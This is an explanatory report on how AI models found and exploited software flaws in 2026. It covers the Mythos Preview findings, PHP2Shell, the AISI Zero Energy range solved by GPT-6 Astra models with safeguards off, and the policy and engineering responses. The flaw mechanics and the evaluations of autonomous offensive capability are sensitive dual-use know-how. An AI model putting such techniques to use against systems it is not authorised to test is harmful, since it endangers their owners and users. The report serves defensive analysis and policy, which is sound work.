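The attacker in the firewall campaign usually gave up on networks whose owners had installed patches. But no patch exists for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and during 2026 AI models found thousands of such flaws. Researchers found most of them with AI and reported them to the makers, but at least one criminal group also used AI to find flaws.

### A criminal zero-day

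In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group said it had disrupted what it believed was the first known zero-day exploit developed with help from an AI model. Jungco (2026) reports in *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Build Zero-Day Exploit* that the target was a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication.

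Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. The owners of the 600 firewalls had not required it. An attacker who can bypass it can use guessed or stolen passwords even against owners who followed the standard advice.

HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the defect as a logic flaw involving a hard-coded trust assumption. Suppose, for example, that the programmer of the coaches' site writes an exception into the program so that people in the club's office needn't enter a code. Every line does what the programmer intended, but the site is unsafe if the exception also covers somebody outside the office. Scanners miss this flaw for the same reason they miss absent ownership checks, but a language model can read the exception and assess whether it is justified.

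Google did not name the tool. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google caught the group before mass exploitation began. It adds that Google could not say which model the criminals had used, but didn't believe it was its own Gemini. The case is good evidence that criminals can use AI to find and exploit an unpublished flaw. None of these accounts mentions a victim, so they don't show that anyone used the flaw to break in.

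### Old flaws in careful software

A month earlier, on April 7, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, giving it first to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe about a month of testing at Anthropic. They ran the model many times on the source code of well-known programs, and it could run each program to check suspected flaws. It reported thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them without human steering.

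More than 99% of the flaws had no patch when Anthropic published, so Carlini and colleagues describe only a few.

The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. It lets a stranger crash a machine over the network. The code that keeps track of received data checks the end of a range but not its start, which does no harm by itself. A second error causes a crash only under a condition that looks impossible, but an integer overflow can produce it. Computers store numbers in a fixed space, and an overflow happens when a number grows too large for that space and wraps round, like the mileage counter of an old car.

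FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to read and convert files, had a flaw that went unnoticed for 16 years. It uses a certain number to mean "empty", but in an extreme case a real value can equal that number, and FFmpeg then writes outside the memory it has reserved. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code around it. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

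The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is much more serious because it gives a stranger complete control of a machine that shares files over the network. It is a textbook buffer overflow. The programmer wrote a length check but set the limit larger than the space available. The model found this flaw and wrote a working exploit with no help after the initial request.

Mythos Preview also found an out-of-bounds write in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs separate from another's. Anthropic withheld the product's name because the flaw had no patch. The monitor's developers had used a memory-safe language, the remedy that CISA and the FBI recommend for such errors. These languages let programmers switch off the automatic checks where a program has to deal directly with the hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. The model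 could not turn the flaw into a working attack.

The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. An attacker would have to budget for the whole search. Even so, $20,000 is a small sum for a government or a successful criminal group.

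Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders could not check the claims about unpatched flaws at the time. Anthropic tried to make up for this by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, so that readers can later confirm it had them in April. It also paid security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This supports the general picture but doesn't establish the total. Anthropic sent the most serious findings for review first, so the 198 are probably not typical of the thousands of findings.

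An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working exploit, and AI models improved more at this step than at finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model that ran the gym's booking agent, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

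Linux was harder to exploit. The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), including several that a stranger could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it still could not exploit any of these remotely, because Linux has further layers of protection. It did succeed in attacks that begin with an ordinary user account on the machine, often by combining two to four flaws.

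### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, people attacked websites through flaws that researchers had investigated with AI. PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, its maintainers issued emergency patches for two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, which together let someone without a login run code on a web server. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) lists both with a severity of 9.2 out of 10. The nickname PHP2Shell echoes React2Shell, a flaw with a similar effect.

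Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that the flaws were about a decade old. On the day of the patch, CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit them. Five days later it added them to its catalogue of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies until October 29 to fix their systems. David (2026) writes in *Check Your PHP Version* that attempts at exploitation began before the patch came out. If so, PHP2Shell was a zero-day in the strict sense. David's account is consistent with CISA's first statement, since the attempts may have failed or CISA may not have heard of them yet.

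Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. OpenAI says that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. But David cites the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, as saying that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Work on a fix then stalled for months. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that the small team of maintainers knew of the bug long before the public did. AI-assisted research in August 2026 proved how dangerous it was. Cross reports that researchers at the security company Wiz, which helped to disclose the flaws, said the best AI models had made it much easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit.

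For that flaw, AI's main contribution was to show that a known bug was an emergency. Software projects have long lists of reported bugs, and maintainers have to guess which ones an attacker could use. If a model can test every bug on such a list, an attacker may find a serious vulnerability among those the maintainers have already seen and put aside.

The 70% figure is the share of sites that use PHP. The share that attackers could enter depends on the PHP version and how quickly someone installed the patch, which many owners leave to a hosting company. Others may have believed they were safe because they had updated WordPress, the popular publishing program written in PHP, but Cross reports that a WordPress update does not repair PHP itself. The Dutch government's cyber security centre took its own website offline as a precaution.

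### What the counts measure

Data on many flaws from the first half of 2026 is less alarming than the single case of PHP2Shell. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* summarises a report by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI. Attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities disclosed in that period.

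With only 14 cases, VulnCheck's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so it rules out a large difference but not a modest one.

VulnCheck's percentage is also weak evidence about criminals who use AI to look for flaws. The 1,061 flaws include only those with a public record that credits AI, and such credits come mostly from researchers who report what they find. The criminals Google caught had no reason to register their discovery. The percentage therefore shows how often attackers exploit flaws found mostly by defenders, who usually have a patch ready before they publish.

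Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview began in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. When the count ended, attackers had had hardly any time to exploit the flaws these programmes found in June.

VulnCheck counted 495 known exploited vulnerabilities in the same six months. The count includes flaws that attackers used before or after a patch, so it does not measure zero-days alone or the number of victims. Nearly a third of the flaws were in content management systems, the programs that website owners use to publish pages, which fits the preference for easy targets in the incident records. The estimate that attackers used 29% of the 2025 flaws in CISA's catalogue before disclosure is a closer measure of zero-days, but it covers all attackers, whether or not they used AI.

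Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the average time between a flaw's publication on the CVE list and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A few flaws that attackers pick up years later can raise an average like this a lot. And if the 2026 figure includes only flaws published that year, none could have a delay of more than six months, so the average would have dropped even if attackers had not changed. Attackers exploited some flaws, such as React2Shell, much faster than the average.

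Microsoft's monthly security updates show the largest jump. The July 2026 update fixed 622 vulnerabilities, three times as many as the June update, which had set a record with 206. These figures count repairs to Microsoft's own products, not attacks. Microsoft had begun using an AI system to search for vulnerabilities, and the flaws it finds may have been there for years, so the increase doesn't mean that the software became three times worse in a month.

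The total is good news for people who install updates promptly. For others it brings risk as well as benefit, because attackers can work backwards from a patch, as Calif warned after HTTP/2 Bomb, and exploit a previously unknown flaw on machines that haven't been updated. Carlini and colleagues tested this risk with 100 known memory errors in Linux from 2024 and 2025. Mythos Preview selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit succeeded.

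### Zero Energy

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker everything. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Until recently, the Institute deliberately included a weak route into each network. Its researchers acknowledged that these networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

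The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company, takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts. Neither model could yet complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

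The Institute designed its next network, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It imitates the internal network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design, which follows many standard defensive practices. Most importantly, nobody planted a flaw in it. The Institute spent five months on it and expected it to challenge models for some time.

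The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
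| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

A fault in the Institute's equipment cut short the twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to reports that a model had done in five hours what took people five months. The five months went into building the network, and nobody has published how long a human team would need to break into it.

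The models received a goal but no hints. The Institute says they treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. OpenAI places both models at "Critical", the highest level in its framework for cyber risk. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions of that level, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general aim. The Institute considers its results consistent with the "Critical" rating.

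The test has important limits, most of which the Institute lists itself.

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe what a member of the public can do with the model.
- The network had automatic protection software but no security staff. A real team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack.
- It was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
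- One of Windows' stronger protections was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the newest patches.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the Institute had intended.

The last of these matters most for judging software quality. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore much better evidence that models can spread through a well-run network than that they can enter one from the internet. The next version will test the two starting points separately. Specialists spent five months on this network and had experts review it, but they still made a setup mistake, so even careful people can make basic errors.

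The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is reliable on this network but not that it would succeed on twelve different ones. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

GPT-6 Astra's results were more mixed when Irregular tested it on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some tasks required the model to discover a new vulnerability. It solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the top level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of the three lower levels. Astra solved a larger share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

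### Few signs of new types

Almost all the flaws that these accounts describe were new only in the sense that nobody had reported them.

| Flaw | Time in the code | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass | Google did not name the tool | Misplaced trust in a login check |
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Missing range check and integer overflow |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | Out-of-bounds write |
| FreeBSD | 17 years | Buffer overflow |
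| Virtual machine monitor | Anthropic did not name the product | Out-of-bounds write |
| PHP2Shell (two flaws) | About 10 years | Lets a stranger run code, which is an effect and not a type |

The first five are unpublished flaws of familiar kinds. PHP2Shell is harder to classify, because many types of mistake can let a stranger run code. The developer who noticed signs of trouble in 2024 evidently recognised some kind of bug, so it is probably not a completely new type.

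Five of the six flaws are of familiar types and it is undecided whether the sixth is new, but this tally is less informative than it looks. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because software can confirm them automatically, so their examples were bound to be of familiar types. New types are also so rare, whoever is looking, that six examples would probably have included none.

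Zero Energy may be the exception. The Institute describes the models' work there as original research, and Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques. But a new technique can use known weaknesses. HTTP/2 Bomb, for example, was a new combination of two weaknesses that people had known about for ten years. The systems in Zero Energy also lacked recent patches, so some of their weaknesses may already have been published. The attacks seem to have been new, but it is unclear whether any of the underlying flaws were.

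Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI is making "the old vulnerabilities cheaper to discover and exploit". The evidence so far fits this view better than the idea that AI has created new kinds of weakness.

### Why careful engineering missed them

Caruana blamed inadequate testing for the old flaws that Mythos models found. That explanation is hard to accept for FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of altered or random files and checks for crashes.

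Fuzzing works well when many different inputs cause a crash, and badly when only a very unusual one does. Suppose a crash requires two 32-bit numbers in a file to have exactly the right values. A random file has one chance in 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, of having both. At 10,000 files a second, the average wait would be about 58 million years. Good fuzzers do better than chance because they keep the files that reach new parts of the program and alter those further. But that helps only if the program behaves differently as the numbers get closer to the right values, and often it doesn't. Someone who reads the code can work out the required values directly.

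People also review the code, but the errors in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are hard to spot by reading one piece at a time. A reviewer who noticed the missing check in OpenBSD could have shown that it did no harm on its own. A reviewer of FFmpeg in 2003 would have been right to approve the code, since the mistake did not become a vulnerability until the 2010 rewrite. To catch it then, someone would have had to remember an assumption in code that the rewrite did not seem to affect.

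Repeating the same kind of review doesn't necessarily find more flaws. Suppose a program with 1,000 flaws goes through three reviews, each of which finds 90% of the flaws that are left. If the reviews miss flaws at random, about one remains (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if there are 50 flaws that none of the reviews can detect, those remain along with about one of the other 950, and a fourth review of the same kind would find almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but this could plausibly explain how software can pass decades of testing and still have dozens of flaws when a different kind of reviewer examines it.

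The FreeBSD flaw was an elementary mistake. The code compared a length with the wrong limit, and a reviewer who looked closely at that line might well have caught it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such code because they assume somebody must have checked it already. Developers can instead run a model on every important file, including those that people assume are safe. The standard protections against buffer overflows also happened not to cover this code.

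Older tools are even weaker at finding logic flaws like the one in the two-factor login. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could identify what a login function was supposed to do and where the code did something else. They say they could not confirm these findings as reliably as they could confirm memory errors.

### What is left of the strong claim

The strong claim is true only if the makers could reasonably have avoided every flaw. The OpenBSD flaw is the best counterexample. OpenBSD's developers put security first, the flaw could do damage only when two errors combined with an overflow, and no reviewer had reported it in 27 years. No large program would meet a standard that counts this as bad building.

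The other cases are less clear. FreeBSD's programmers could in principle have avoided their mistake. PHP's maintainers had a warning two years in advance, and a project with more staff might have acted on it. A supporter of the strong claim could fairly count both as engineering failures, even though the website owners who depended on PHP could have done nothing about the flaw before October 21.

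The same supporter could point out that in none of these cases is an attacker documented using AI to break in through a flaw that a careful maker had missed. Google stopped the criminals in its case early. Researchers found the flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and Zero Energy was a simulation. Attackers did exploit PHP2Shell, but the published accounts attribute the use of AI to the researchers. A strict reader could therefore say that the strong claim still fits the known attacks.

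In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched open-source programs. It wrote its exploits against systems with their defences switched on. An attacker with a similar model would not have to rely on a software maker's carelessness. The subtitle of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

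Good engineering still helped in these tests. Linux had many flaws, but its extra layers of defense kept Mythos Preview from exploiting any of them over a network, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks. Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an attack impossible without a further flaw from those that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to lose much of its value, because a model can easily repeat a tedious step thousands of times.

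## Why weak software persists, and what better building would prevent

Programmers have had good remedies for most of these flaws for decades, and many cost almost nothing. A short list of permitted field names would have protected McKinsey's chatbot, and one more ownership check would have protected the gym's waitlist. Some programmers don't know the remedies, but a bigger problem is that companies often gain little by applying them.

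### What a buyer cannot see

Suppose a gym is choosing booking software. Half the products are well built and worth $1,000 a year to the gym. The other half are worth only $600, because hackers will break into them. They all look the same in a demonstration, so the gym will pay at most the average, $800, for any of them. If a well-built product costs $900 a year to supply, its maker loses $100 on every sale and eventually lowers its quality or leaves the market. Only the badly built products are left, and gyms that realise this will pay no more than $600. A gym that could recognise good software would have paid $950 for it.

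The numbers are invented, but the argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which was about used cars. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, applied it to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He added that customers in many software markets want what everybody else uses. The first product to become popular can dominate for years, so a company has good reason to release early and deal with security later.

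Anderson pointed out that the seller usually chooses and pays the evaluator who certifies a product, and so has an incentive to pick a lenient one. A certificate can therefore be less useful to a software buyer than a mechanic's inspection is to someone buying a used car.

AI may make it easier for buyers to see how secure a product is. With the seller's permission, a buyer could have an AI agent attack the product before signing the contract. Breaking into the Zero Energy test network with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, which is little compared with most business software contracts. However, a single test that found nothing would be only weak evidence that the product is secure.

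Officials increasingly describe the problem in economic terms. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services". Whitehouse saw too little commercial incentive to adopt and maintain them.

### Who bears the loss

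When criminals exploited the flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, they took data about almost 95 million people, few of whom probably had any say in whether it was used. An infected television may keep showing films while it helps to flood someone else's server with traffic, so neither its owner nor its manufacturer has much reason to spend money on fixing the problem.

Anderson's example was cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong or pay the money back. In Britain the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. Anderson concluded that the party able to prevent a loss should have to pay for it.

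The British government may make technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Its 2026 budget included plans to consult on the idea.

Fault is often shared, though. In the firewall campaign, the owners had left administration pages open to the internet and reused weak passwords. Fortinet could perhaps have designed its firewalls to refuse such a setup. A court would have to divide the blame, and makers would presumably write their manuals to reduce their share.

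### Old systems

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, puts much of the blame on owners. At the launch of the agency's annual report in November 2026, Horne accused organisations of "doing tech on the cheap" by delaying upgrades and running systems that their makers no longer support. Engineers call the resulting backlog technical debt.

Each delay in updating a system can look sensible at the time. Suppose updates cost $20,000 a year, and the owner puts the chance of a $500,000 break-in at 2% a year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so skipping the updates is cheaper. If AI agents raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes $50,000 and the updates are worth paying for, but the owner won't know this without redoing the estimate. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now warns that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

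Some of the most widely used software, such as PHP, has no seller. PHP has only a small team of maintainers. Making sellers liable would not have given them more time for the stalled PHP2Shell fix unless the companies that build products on PHP had responded by paying for its upkeep.

### How safe is the code that AI writes?

AI models now write much of the new software, so the number of flaws to find in a few years will depend on how securely they write it.

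*BaxBench* (2025) tested models on writing the server side of web applications much like the coaches' site. Its 392 tasks combined 28 application descriptions with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers first checked whether each program did its job, then ran real exploits against it, including injection and path traversal. They counted a program as insecure only if an exploit worked. This avoids the false alarms that code-scanning tools raise, but it misses any flaw nobody wrote an exploit for.

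OpenAI's o1 produced working programs for 62% of the tasks, the most of any model. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. No model wrote programs that were both working and secure for much more than a third of the tasks. Results were worse in less popular frameworks, probably because the models had seen fewer examples of them. Reminding a model about security made its code safer but sometimes broke the program.

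Those models are now several generations old. A later academic test, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), gave coding agents 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that worked for 61% of the requests, but code that both worked and was secure for only 10.5% of the requests.

The most recent figures come from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for developers. Its *Agent Security League* ranks 21 combinations of model and coding agent, two of which use GPT-5.5.

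| Coding agent running GPT-5.5 | Code that works | Code that is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% |

A better coding agent raised the share of working code by 22 percentage points but the share of secure code by less than two. This fits the lemons argument well. Users notice at once when a program doesn't work, so the makers of coding agents have a strong incentive to fix such failures, while a missing ownership check can go unnoticed for years. These entries date from April 2026, before the GPT-6 models, so newer agents may do better.

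None of this shows that AI writes worse code than people do. *BaxBench* did not test human programmers, and the 200 feature requests were chosen because human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability when implementing them, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. The evidence better supports a worry about volume. Monthly commits on GitHub roughly doubled between April and August 2026, and if the rate of mistakes per commit stayed the same, the number of new flaws each month roughly doubled too.

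### Removing a whole type of flaw

Suppose the coaches' site inserts stored text into its pages in 500 places, and its programmer remembers to encode the text 99% of the time. An attacker needs only one place where the programmer forgot. On average there will be five, and the chance that there are none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Many modern web frameworks reverse the default by encoding all text unless the programmer switches encoding off. Forgetting about encoding then does no harm, and a reviewer needs to check only the few places where it is off. Parameterised queries and deny-by-default permissions work on the same principle.

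Google has published the best measurements of this approach, for memory errors in its Android operating system. In 2019 these errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google began writing new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, but left most of the old C and C++ code alone. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that the share fell to 24% by 2024. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 a year to fewer than 50. According to Google's *Rust in Android* (2025), the share then dropped below 20%.

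Vander Stoep and Rebert explain that the number fell so far, even with the old code still running, because people gradually find and fix flaws as code ages. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, which means the number halves roughly every two to three years. Most of Android's memory errors were therefore in recent code, and changing the language of new code removed their main source.

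Google also found one potential memory error in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. Its C and C++ code has historically had around 1,000 per million lines. One error is too few to give an exact rate for Rust, but the true rate is unlikely to be above 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it.

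The discoveries of 2026 weaken one part of Google's reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview found more flaws in code that was 16 to 27 years old than we would expect if flaws became as rare with age as Google concluded. The decline Google measured partly reflects the limits of human reviewers and older tools. Leaving old C code alone was reasonable when few people could find its remaining flaws, but it is riskier now.

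A bigger limitation is that most AI-assisted attackers haven't been using memory errors. *Кібератаки, проведені штучним інтелектом, викрили роки слабкої турботи про кібербезпеку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites the NCSC's November post on the problems under attack. The agency wrote that these were neglected weak points, such as exposed systems with easily guessed passwords and unprotected APIs, rather than new memory-corruption vulnerabilities or even known but unpatched ones. Rewriting that software in Rust would have made little difference to those attacks.

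Makers can also prevent setup mistakes by design. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices such as cameras and televisions since April 2024. Nobody seems to have published figures on the effect of such measures that are as good as Android's.

### Finding flaws one at a time

In 2001 Anderson used a calculation to explain why finding and fixing flaws one at a time favours the attacker. In a hypothetical example, a program has 10,000 flaws. Its maker finds and fixes 1,000 of them, and an attacker finds one. If both search at random, there is a 90% chance that the maker has not fixed the flaw the attacker found.

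AI changes this calculation in two ways. The maker may be able to find most of the flaws instead of a tenth of them. And if the attacker uses a similar model, the two searches will no longer be independent, because similar models should tend to find similar flaws. A maker who searches thoroughly before release may therefore remove most of what the attacker's model would have found. But the overlap won't be complete, because even the same model finds different flaws from run to run.

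The volume of results so far is impressive. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. The British government has also tested AI on its own networks, in a pilot called Project DROMOS. The pilot was meant to last four weeks, but the government extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

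These counts are harder to interpret than Google's. On Android, a falling number of vulnerabilities was a sign of success. A thousand fixes to Linux in a month could mean that developers are clearing a backlog of old flaws that will eventually run out, or that programmers are adding new ones nearly as fast.

Publishing so many patches could also have helped attackers, who can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. But in September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. In late November the NCSC did report a rise, but it was in attacks through neglected passwords and APIs, so the patches probably didn't cause it.

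### Why installing patches has not kept up

AI has greatly sped up finding flaws and, to a lesser extent, writing patches. System owners then have to learn that a patch exists, work out which machines need it, check that it won't break anything else, and find a time to restart systems that people are using.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that we should expect this gap. An attacker's agent gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker no harm. A defender's agent acts on live systems, where a patch might disable the company's remote access or a new firewall rule might block its orders. It is also hard to prove that such a change prevented an attack. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attacker taking down the company's systems and a colleague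 doing so by mistake.

The fear is well founded. Cloudflare's 2019 outage began when the company distributed a security rule worldwide within seconds. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

By Little's law, the average number of patches waiting to be installed equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time taken to install one. Suppose a company receives 100 patches a month and takes 43 days on average to install each, which matches Verizon's median for fully patching a serious flaw. About 143 patches are then outstanding at any time (100 ÷ 30 × 43). If the number of patches doubles and the company installs them no faster, the backlog also doubles, to about 287. Installing each patch within 12 hours would reduce the backlog to three or four, even at the doubled rate.

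Automatic updates make sense for a gym's website or a home computer, where an hour's outage does little harm and nobody is going to test patches anyway. A hospital or a power company has more to lose from a bad patch. In such cases, Chismon suggests judging each automated action by its reach and impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether someone can reverse it.

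### What the British agency advises

The NCSC has been preparing organisations for this since the spring. Its *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) told them to expect a rush of updates as AI uncovered decades of technical debt. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the main recommendations were to update internet-facing systems first, automate updates where possible, and accept that some old technology can't be made secure.

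In its November post on the attacks then under way by tools such as ARTEX, the NCSC wrote that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its advice included rate limits and decoys, which both exploit the way these tools attack. Rate limits slow down an agent that tries thousands of passwords. A decoy, such as a fake key or an unused login page, alerts the owner when someone touches it. Employees have no reason to do so, so false alarms are rare. An agent that tries everything is more likely than a human attacker to set it off. Martin notes the NCSC's warning that future tools may be built for stealth, which would weaken both defences.

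A week later, after Zero Energy, the agency went further. The December advice, as KBY Technologies describes it, has three priorities.

- Reduce what is exposed to the internet. Owners should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online and move many of the remaining systems behind a corporate login. They should patch what is left "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously.
- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, owners should assume that an intruder may already be inside.
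- Strengthen everything else, with passkeys or a second proof of identity at login, backups that somebody has tested, and rehearsed plans for an attack.

Owners may be able to patch within hours and still heed Chismon's caution. The advice to patch that fast applies to systems that strangers can reach, and once an owner has disconnected the rest, there may be few enough of these to test each patch quickly. Putting systems behind a corporate gateway also carries a risk, because the gateway is itself software exposed to the internet. The 600 firewalls in the campaign that AWS studied were supposed to provide that kind of protection.

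The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It also says the Zero Energy results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

### What European law requires

Unlike advice, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, may change what a seller earns or loses, because it sets minimum standards for almost all hardware and software products sold in the EU.

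| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The Act came into force |
| September 11, 2026 | Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | All the other main requirements |

A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller one. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

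From December 2027, makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must ship it with secure default settings, control access to it, limit the parts that outsiders can reach, and make it somewhat resistant to denial-of-service attacks. They must list the product's components and provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use it, normally at least five years. Where it suits the product, updates should install automatically unless the user opts out. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

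This addresses the lemons problem fairly directly. If the law keeps the worst products off the market, a careful maker no longer has to compete with them on price. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is also reasonable, since it doesn't punish a maker for an unnoticed flaw like the one in OpenBSD.

But the Act covers products, and several of the break-ins involved systems that weren't products. McKinsey built its chatbot for its own staff and never sold it. Medicare's statistics portal was a public service. The gym's booking software would probably be covered only if it came as part of a product, such as a phone app that depends on the supplier's server. Volunteers who write open-source software without charging for it are exempt, and the foundations that support them have lighter duties and pay no fines. Apart from the reporting duty, the Act doesn't apply to products sold before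 December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them, so it mostly doesn't cover the old systems that worry the NCSC.

### Attacks that good code does not stop

*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the security blogger MalwareTech, describes Emotet, a malicious program that had infected 1.6 million systems by the time police took it down in January 2021. Emotet copied a victim's emails and contact list, then sent malicious messages from the victim's own address to people who knew and trusted the victim. It didn't need a software flaw to spread, so every mail program involved could have worked as its makers intended.

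In Verizon's breach data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, and slightly more, 35%, began with deception or with stolen or guessed passwords. Perfect code would have removed the first step from at most that 31%, which is only a rough guide to how many breaches it would have prevented. The number would be reduced because some of those attackers would have tried another route. But perfect code could also have stopped some breaches that began with deception, because attackers who start with a deceptive message often need a flaw later to get any further.

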